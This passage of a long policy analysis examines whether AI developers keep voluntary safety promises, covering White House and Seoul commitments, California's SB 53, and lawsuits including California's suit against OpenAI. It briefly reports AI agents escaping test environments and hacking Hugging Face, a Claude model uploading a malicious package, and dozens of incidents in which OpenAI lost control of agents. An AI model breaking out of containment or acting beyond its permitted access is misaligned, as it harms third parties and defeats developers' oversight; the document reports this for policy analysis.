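The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking (marking audio or images as AI-generated), but many of them earned the points by not making audio or images. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

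Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then discussed the rest. If each scorer had awarded points to about half the indicators at random, they would have agreed on about 50%, so 76% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, they ask how much progress on privacy would fulfill a promise of "advancing privacy".

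Even a well-documented practice may not work. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 100% for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. Both companies tested their models as they had promised, but in 2026 their tests did harm. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public software library.

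Moreno and Aaronson (2025), in *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, examined company documents and also questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok directly. They found significant gaps between the principles the companies advocate and what they do. Four chatbots are too few to show whether companies with more principles have wider gaps.

The White House scores also have no baseline, so a company that already tested its models in 2022 earned the same points as one that started because of the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, this is another selection effect, this time because the more willing companies signed first.

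### One list can't show the effect of length

All 16 companies signed essentially the same eight commitments, so list length can't explain why OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. For the same reason, the scores can't show whether companies would have done better with four commitments or worse with 20.

But the companies differed in how many other promises they had made. Nine of the 16 were also original signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which gave them eight more promises. These nine averaged 64% on the White House list, while the other seven averaged less than 40%. The nine should have scored lower if making promises in one document made companies less likely to keep those in another.

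Most of this gap probably reflects which companies signed. Six of the nine belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, whose members averaged 74%. These companies have large safety teams and publish a lot about their models. The other three Seoul signatories, Cohere, IBM and Inflection, averaged 44%, only slightly more than the companies that hadn't signed in Seoul. The comparison shows no sign of dilution, but three companies are too few to rule it out.

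### A correlation from eight points

The eight commitments vary in how many indicators they contain, so we can ask whether companies score worse on commitments with more indicators. The table ranks the commitments twice, from fewest indicators to most and from lowest average score to highest. Tied commitments each get the average of the ranks they would occupy.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Rank by indicators | Rank by score |
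|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 3 | 3.5 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 6 | 5 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 3 | 1 |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% | 1 | 2 |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 6 | 8 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 8 | 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 6 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 3 | 3.5 |

The study's table of scores lists 23% for weight security instead of 17%, because Palantir meets all three indicators in the table but none in the text. Weight security ranks the same either way.

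A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). If *d* is the difference between a commitment's two ranks, the squares of *d* add up to 11.5 over the eight commitments, and

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 11.5) / (8 × 63) ≈ +0.86

Companies scored better on commitments with more indicators, the opposite of what a simple version of dilution would predict. The correlation would pass the usual test of statistical significance, which requires about 0.74 with eight points, but there are three reasons to give it little weight.

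The result depends on how Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators. One indicator is whether red-teaming covers every listed risk, which only two companies satisfied. Another is whether the company belongs to a forum for sharing information, which all 16 satisfied. Without these two, red-teaming would have two indicators and an average of 47%, and information sharing would have three and an average of 38%. The correlation would fall to about 0.7 and no longer be significant.

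The subject of each commitment also affects its score. Public reporting has the most indicators, and a company that keeps this commitment creates the public evidence it needs to score well. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of weight security private. Public reporting would therefore probably still score higher than weight security if each had four indicators.

Most importantly, the number of indicators measures how detailed a commitment is, not how many commitments a company has made. At most, the correlation suggests that companies do better on more detailed commitments. That would fit the finding that precise standards for human rights institutions had more influence than flexible ones, but eight commitments are too few to separate the effect of detail from the effect of subject.

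### What companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul, companies promised to write down how they would assess their models' risks and at what thresholds they would act, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In the resulting documents, called frontier safety frameworks, each developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

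In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Only twelve companies had published one by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Even if all twelve were original signatories, at least four of the sixteen had missed the deadline by many months. That is a poor record for a promise that requires only a document, which anyone can check.

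In their review for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them taken from industries with long experience of serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54%, so standards that no AI company can meet yet don't fully explain the low scores.

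The review mainly criticizes the companies for being vague. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds use words like "severe" without saying how severity would be measured. A company can therefore publish the thresholds it promised in Seoul without giving outsiders a way to tell when it has crossed one.

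Vague promises also distort the compliance share. A company that promises to consider pausing training where appropriate can hardly break that promise, so it may end up with a better record than a company that promises to pause when an internal test gives a certain result, even if both behave the same way. A study of list length that ignored precision could easily count vague promises as well-kept ones.

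Stelling and colleagues graded the content of the frameworks, and they acknowledge that what companies do may differ from it. Their scoring also assumes that more commitments are better, because a framework gains points for each criterion it addresses and loses none for covering too much. Critics of long lists assume the opposite. A framework could score highly on all 65 criteria even if it were too long for the company's staff to follow.

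Other scorecards have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues mention the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators, and Wang and colleagues describe a transparency index with 100. The researchers who designed the scorecards set these totals, so the totals don't measure how many promises a company has made.

### When companies change their promises

Developers can revise their own principles, and some have. In February 2025, for example, Google deleted from its 2018 principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

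Deletions are easier to spot in an archive than weakened wording. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their frameworks less specific or less demanding without clearly explaining why. A company that changes "will pause" to "may pause" still has the same number of promises, so neither a count of its principles nor its compliance share would show the change. Because companies often publish no record of their revisions, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

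Several frameworks also judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one developer lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules. Adding or removing principles wouldn't fix this, because the promise would still depend on what competitors do.

The newest joint promise is an accord on "super intelligence" that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the government was considering making them binding. Basu (2026) summarizes part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

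The accord's four layers of oversight can't be compared by number with the eight commitments from 2023, because the accord mostly concerns who checks a company, while the 2023 list mostly concerns what the company does. It is also too early to judge whether the companies are keeping the accord.

Companies sometimes do more than they promised. That same month, Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). The White House commitments covered outside testing of major new models, not continuing access to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that evaluators with access much like an employee's had since begun work.

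In the same essay, from 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the decision. According to Gangwar, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

The delay seems to put Anthropic at a significant disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so it now has public shareholders who may object to falling behind. This is some evidence against the view that competition always pushes developers to do the minimum.

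Amodei gives the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment as the two main reasons for the delay. Anthropic promised to protect its weights in 2023, and its score of 67% for doing so was one of the best in Wang and colleagues' study. More than three years after the promise, the company decided that its security wasn't yet good enough for its next model. It may have kept the promise and still fallen short because the level of protection it needed kept rising.

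None of the eight White House commitments required such a delay, so the delay wouldn't improve Anthropic's score on them. Measures of constitutional compliance likewise give governments no credit for respecting rights missing from their constitutions. A company's list of principles can therefore understate or exaggerate its restraint.

### Do countries with more principles do more about them?

The nearest thing to a study of how the number of AI principles relates to their application is about countries. Tidjon and Khomh counted principles and collected 121 "implementations", their term for laws, standards, software tools, training courses and other means of applying the principles. The principles came from 29 countries and the implementations from 14, so at least 15 countries had principles but no implementation in the sample.

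The United States had 167 of the 521 mentions of principles, by far the most, followed by the United Kingdom with 53. Tidjon and Khomh also found these two countries the most favourable for investment, business and research in AI. A country with many AI companies and researchers will produce more documents of every kind, including principles and tools, so this pattern doesn't show that having more principles led to more action. Each country's count also combines all its documents, so the 167 mentions could come from many short lists.

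The implementations are also a poor measure of conduct. Twenty-six of the 121 are guidelines, which, like principles, are only text, and only 20 are laws or regulations. A free software tool for detecting bias counts as an implementation whether or not any developer uses it. The data date from 2022 or earlier, before most current AI laws and before the joint commitments companies made at the White House and in Seoul.

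### A dataset that could test dilution

No study seems to have compared the number of AI principles a developer has adopted with how well it keeps them. The existing scorecards either apply one list to every company or grade documents instead of conduct. Testing dilution would require a dataset that follows individual promises over time, with a separate entry for each promise, company and half-year. Each entry would need to record:

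- **The wording**, including every later change, so that a deleted or weakened promise doesn't disappear from the company's record.
- **The company's other promises** in force at the time, across all its documents. Overlapping promises should count once.
- **Precision**, measured by whether two outsiders would agree on what would break the promise.
- **Conduct**, with separate codes for promises that the company kept, promises that it broke, and cases where nobody outside the company can tell. The evidence should come from regulators, courts, journalists and evaluators as well as the company itself.

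Researchers could then check whether a company keeps its older promises less often after it adds new ones. They would also need to compare each company with others that added none in the same period, because a new law or a scandal could change every company's behaviour.

Researchers could start with the White House scores, because Wang and colleagues released all 480 with their reasons and sources. Archived documents could be used to score the same 30 indicators for April 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and again for later dates. If dilution is strong, compliance with the White House commitments should have fallen among the nine companies that signed in Seoul, relative to the seven that didn't. Researchers could also check whether the two groups were already diverging before May 2024, as Chilton and Versteeg did for earlier trends in their study of constitutions.

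Sixteen companies probably wouldn't be enough, however. Suppose developers with short lists keep 70% of their promises and those with long lists keep 60%. A study would need about 350 independent promises in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The White House data contain 480 scores, but a company that does well on one indicator tends to do well on others. Judging by how much the companies' totals vary, the 480 scores provide only about as much information for comparing companies as 100 independent scores would. Adding more companies would therefore help much more than dividing the same promises into smaller parts.

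Overlap between the lists would complicate the results. Several of the promises made in Seoul repeat or extend those made at the White House, such as the promise to test models for severe risks. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that sets out all its commitments and shows where they overlap. If one safety test satisfies three promises, signing two more lists adds little work, and signing them may give staff another reason to run the test. A study would have to separate repeated duties from new ones, because only the new duties would compete with the old ones for the company's time and money.

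## Does it help if a principle can be enforced in court?

A company short of time and money will usually attend first to the duties that are most expensive to neglect, and courts can make neglect more expensive. Courts did little to make governments keep the rights in their constitutions, but they have more power over companies. The closest evidence comes from American laws on face scans and fingerprints. Lawsuits under these laws have cost technology companies billions of dollars and changed some of their products. AI developers now face lawsuits too, but most of the claims against them are still unproven.

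### What a court needs

Taking a broken promise to court requires a duty precise enough to judge, someone entitled to sue, access to the evidence, and a remedy that costs the company more than compliance would. The table compares a vague principle with a precise duty, assuming that neither is backed by law.

| | "AI should be fair" | "An outside evaluator will test each major model for 30 days before release" |
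|---|---|---|
| Precise duty | No. Fairness could mean equal acceptance rates, equal error rates or one rule for everybody | Yes, once the text defines "major" |
| Someone entitled to sue | Nobody, though people whom the software rejects have a clear grievance | Nobody, and few people could show that a skipped test harmed them |
| Access to evidence | Hard. One applicant would need the results of thousands of others | Easier. The company and the evaluator both have the dates |
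| Costly remedy | None | None. A penalty would have to exceed the cost of a month's delay |

It is easy to judge whether the testing promise has been kept, but no one has an obvious reason to sue if it is broken. Unfair software has victims with good reason to sue, but unfairness is harder to judge. Legislators can address both problems by creating a right to sue and a standard for judging claims. In hiring, American discrimination law lets rejected applicants sue, and in 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for judging their claims. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of discrimination. Software that accepts 50% of men and 35% of women fails the test, because 35/50 is only 70%.

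A weakness in any of the four parts reduces the threat as a whole. Suppose a broken promise comes to light half the time, someone entitled to sue does so in 40% of those cases, and half of the suits succeed. The company's chance of paying is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

A company that thinks only about money will break the promise unless the penalty is more than ten times what it saves. If a month's delay would cost it $5 million, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. The penalty could be smaller if the company also faced legal fees and bad publicity, and smaller still if better access to evidence made it more likely to be caught.

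### Promises as advertising

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable without any new AI law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer tells customers it tests every model but doesn't, it may have deceived them, even if no contract mentions testing.

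Courts mostly don't enforce vague principles. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned for breaching the ethics code he had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them because it considered the code aspirational. This was a securities case, but consumer law similarly distinguishes factual claims from sales talk.

A value such as fairness becomes easier to enforce when a company turns it into a claim that somebody can check. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of advertising its product as free of gender and racial bias without adequate evidence. That claim was much easier to challenge than "Our AI is fair" would have been. The company settled and agreed not to misrepresent the software's accuracy or bias, so no court decided whether the claim was deceptive.

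The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way to recover consumers' money. But its settlements can still be severe. Everalbum, a photo app, had told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they switched it on. The FTC alleged that this was untrue for most of them, and in 2021 the company agreed to delete the models it had built with users' photos. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier FTC order.

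Only the FTC can enforce this federal law, so customers have to rely on state law. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state's attorney general sue, as well as private plaintiffs who have lost money or property. A person who was misled by a company about safety but lost neither has no claim under it.

### A law that makes developers follow their own rules

California went further with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature (2025) required each large developer of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing severe risks. Fortune (2026) reports that the law applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* defines these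 as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. But the law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, so a developer can limit what its framework requires by promising little.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a company that breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and National Law Review confirms that private parties can't sue over noncompliance. Whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), but can win only injunctions and legal fees.

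For the smallest company covered, the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than a day's income. An early draft set the maximum at $10 million. A California Assembly committee analysis lists several changes, including that reduction and an exemption for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law also lost liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied.

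The law helps the state get evidence more than it helps the public. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer black out trade secrets and security details, but the developer must justify this and keep the full text for five years, which could help a later investigation. The final bill, *CA SB53*, exempts incident reports from public records requests, so someone harmed by a model can't use such a request to find out whether the developer had reported similar incidents before.

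The first alleged breach came within weeks. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage when a model posed a high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this independence.

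If the dispute reached court, a judge would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. The watchdog's later allegations look easier to settle. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project says that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without giving any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

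OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. A court could check fairly quickly whether the tiers exist, though it might still have to decide whether OpenAI had to publish them. Companies that spread their promises over several documents can expect more arguments about which one binds them.

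No court seems to have ruled on these allegations. If the attorney general proved one violation for each of the three releases and won the maximum penalty each time, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

SB 53 also did not cover the year's best-known incident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state concluded that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a few weeks later it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

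New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the approach as a way to learn about risks before writing stricter rules, but also wants California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 can succeed as a source of information even if its fines are too small to deter anyone.

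### Should the people affected be able to sue?

California's legislators chose to leave enforcement to the state. Laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, are the best test of that choice because three American states regulated the same kind of technology but differed on who could sue.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
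| Who can sue | Anyone whose rights a company violates | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Payment per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Up to $25,000 | Penalties under general consumer law |
| Known cases by mid-2025 | Well over 1,000 | Two | Apparently none |
| Largest recovery | $650 million, from Facebook | $1.4 billion, from Facebook's owner, Meta | None known |

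Illinois companies must publish a policy on how long they keep biometric data and get written consent before collecting it. The number of suits rose sharply after 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue over missing consent without showing any further harm. A mother had brought the case after her 14-year-old son gave a thumbprint for a theme park season pass. Many later suits came from employees who had to scan a finger to clock in.

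Some companies changed their practices after these suits. Facebook users in Illinois sued in 2015 over software that suggested names for the people in photos, and a judge approved the $650 million settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people had claimed a share of at least $345 each. That November, Facebook announced that it was shutting down the system worldwide and deleting the face data of more than a billion people. The suit was probably one reason, but the FTC had also placed conditions on Facebook's use of face recognition in 2019, and the company cited public concern and unclear regulation.

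The link is clearer for Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photos on the internet. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued the company under a state law that lets private parties bring claims. To settle the suit, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop offering the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, not just in that state.

Texas's enforcement of its own law weakens the case for private suits. The state brought no case under the law for 13 years, then sued Meta in February 2022 and Google that October. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024 and Google for $1.375 billion in 2025, each more than twice the largest settlement in Illinois.

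Much of the difference comes from the size of the states. Texas has about 31 million residents and Illinois about 12.7 million, so Meta paid roughly $45 per resident in Texas and $51 in Illinois. Google paid Illinois users $100 million over its photo service, or about $8 per resident, compared with $44 in Texas. The Texas settlement, however, also covered location tracking and private browsing. One attorney general can recover as much money as a large class action, and sometimes more.

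Texas didn't obtain much visible change. Meta had announced the end of its face recognition system three months before Texas sued, and Google said that its settlement required no new changes to its products. Texas also had the advantage of suing after plaintiffs in Illinois had shown that such claims could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Texas money went to the state, while Illinois users received payments, less their lawyers' fees.

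Yet the Texas law may have had an effect long before anyone enforced it. In 2018 Google launched a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, and didn't offer it in Illinois or Texas. Texas hadn't yet sued any company under its law, but a possible penalty of $25,000 per face was apparently enough to worry a careful company with a large legal department. Small employers with fingerprint clocks had less to fear from a busy attorney general, so the thousand or so Illinois suits probably made the most difference among employers like these.

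The lack of lawsuits in Washington is harder to interpret because the state's law excludes data that a company generates from photographs. The suits against Facebook and Google would have been difficult there no matter who had the power to sue.

Private suits can also produce penalties out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle could owe damages for each scan of an employee's finger. The company estimated that damages for about 9,500 workers could reach $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award. A developer facing damages that large might settle even a weak claim, so the size of a settlement is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

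These laws also suited private enforcement unusually well. The duty is precise (get written consent), victims know or can find out that a company scanned their finger, and they can recover a fixed payment without proving a loss. Breaking a promise to test models before release creates no such easily identified victims, so a right to sue over it would do little unless the law said who could sue and what they could recover.

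### Suits against AI developers

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations.

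The state brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and the title page cites both but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat OpenAI's assurances as deceptive, much as the FTC would. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It doesn't depend on any promise, so a developer that had never published a principle could face the same nuisance claim.

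Getting evidence is already the main obstacle, even for a state that can issue subpoenas. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it is isolating its test environments better and adding monitoring, and that the July incident didn't affect customer data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

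The state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money, surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would reach the $1 million maximum for one breach of SB 53, and a court can count many violations in one course of conduct. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation, which works out to about 240,000 violations. How much OpenAI could have to pay depends heavily on whether a court counts incidents, statements, or customers who relied on the statements.

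Four days earlier, four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They will probably have to show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted that staff time spent countering an unlawful practice can count as such a loss.

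In another deception case, Florida accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

One earlier case did produce a preliminary ruling. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used heavily before his suicide. The judge did not decide whether the company was at fault. Character.AI announced that October that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The company announced the change before any court had found it liable, though it also faced pressure from regulators and other families at the time.

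### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

Lawyers can protect a client from being held to its promises by weakening the wording. SB 53 encourages this more than most laws do because the company chooses its own rules. A developer with 20 firm promises in its framework has 20 ways to incur a $1 million penalty, while one that promises only to "consider" safeguards has almost none. Because each firm promise adds legal risk, companies have less reason to pad a list with promises they don't intend to keep, but also less reason to add difficult promises they might keep.

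The risk of being sued over public statements can lead a company to disclose less, as it did at Nike. In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed an activist to sue Nike over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike responded by withholding its next corporate responsibility report. It settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, and in 2005 published a new report that listed more than 700 factories, which was more than it had disclosed before. The effect on disclosure therefore looks temporary, but California's voters had narrowed the right to sue in 2004, so Nike may have resumed reporting partly because the legal risk had fallen.

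For AI, the evidence so far is mostly about when companies made or dropped their promises. The vague safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed date from before SB 53 took effect, and Google dropped its promise about weapons before the law existed. Companies evidently weaken promises even without the threat of enforcement in court. A fair test would count the firm and hedged promises in each framework before and after January 2026, and compare developers above the $500 million threshold with those below it. Both groups are small, though, and developers near the threshold may expect the law to apply to them soon.

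Legislators can limit the problem by writing the duty into law. An Illinois employer can't escape the biometric law by promising less, because the duty to get consent comes from the statute. It can avoid that duty only by not scanning fingers, which also complies with the law. But legislators have to know what to require. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal rules on this point, because duties to evaluate models and liability for harm depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal never defines.

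A second worry is defensive disclosure, where a company publishes warnings mainly so that nobody can later claim to have been misled. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This warning is useful, but it doesn't make such an incident less likely. Warnings can also be used against the company that gives them. California uses OpenAI's years of warnings about AI cyberattacks to argue that the company could foresee one. The non-profits' complaint quotes statements about the dangers of advanced AI from the leaders of four of the companies and from a Google DeepMind paper.

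Making a promise jointly also carries legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". The users claim that a collective slowdown illegally restrains competition. If they win, developers could be sued for making a safety promise together as well as for breaking it, which would give lawyers good reason to advise against signing the next list.

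## Does it help to have an independent enforcer?

A regulator can investigate a developer before anybody has suffered enough harm to sue, and it can demand records that most plaintiffs would struggle to get. Whether it uses these powers depends partly on its independence. The evidence on national human rights institutions suggested that formal safeguards help but can be ineffective in practice. The enforcement record for AI is still short and consists mainly of a New York City law on hiring software, the first months of the EU's powers over AI models, and a handful of data protection cases.

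### What makes an enforcer independent?

An enforcer can be independent in some ways but not others. A regulator may avoid cases that embarrass the government if the government can dismiss its head at will. Even if its head is protected from dismissal, the regulator can still run out of money. It also needs the power to demand information, penalties large enough to matter to companies, and staff who understand the technology. If it has to publish its work, others can see whether it is trying to enforce the rules.

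| | New York City's consumer agency | EU AI Office | Data protection authorities in the EU | Auditors hired by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The mayor appoints its head | Part of the European Commission | Members can lose their posts only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify | The company chooses and can replace them |
| Budget | City budget | EU budget | Separate public budget | The company's fees |
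| Power to demand information | Weak under the hiring law | Strong, up to a model's weights | Strong | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Power to sanction | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and market bans | Fines of up to 4% of turnover, and orders to stop using data | None |
| Technical staff | Could consult the city's technology office | 38 people in its safety unit | Varies by country | Varies by firm |
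| Duty to publish | No public register of bias audits | Must protect developers' business secrets | Annual report | Only if a law or contract requires it |

Formally, data protection authorities are the most independent of the four, and hired auditors are the least. The AI Office has the strongest powers over models, but it is not the best protected from politicians.

### Three duties in New York City

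New York City's Local Law 144 is close to what critics of long lists say they want. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must do three things: have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tools. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

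*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation that Local Law 144 requires. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and reports the result as the impact ratio. The law doesn't require the ratio to meet the four-fifths rule (0.8 or more), so an employer can comply by publishing a much lower one.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits and notices in late 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

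A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgment. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

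The share of covered employers that complied is almost unknown, because it depends on how many used a covered tool. If all 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, only 5% had posted the required audit. If a third used one, the share was about 16%, and if only the 14 that posted audits used one, it was 100%. Wright and colleagues also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, an effect of the law that a search for audits would miss.

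Some employers probably did hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a bad ratio as evidence. The fine for not posting is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

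A longer search had similar results. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public register and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Once the researchers allowed for the missing data, they found that the tools could often have violated the four-fifths rule.

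### Who was checking?

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, waits for complaints. Wright and colleagues noted that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, and they knew of no complaints when they published. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of, and they can't sue under the law either.

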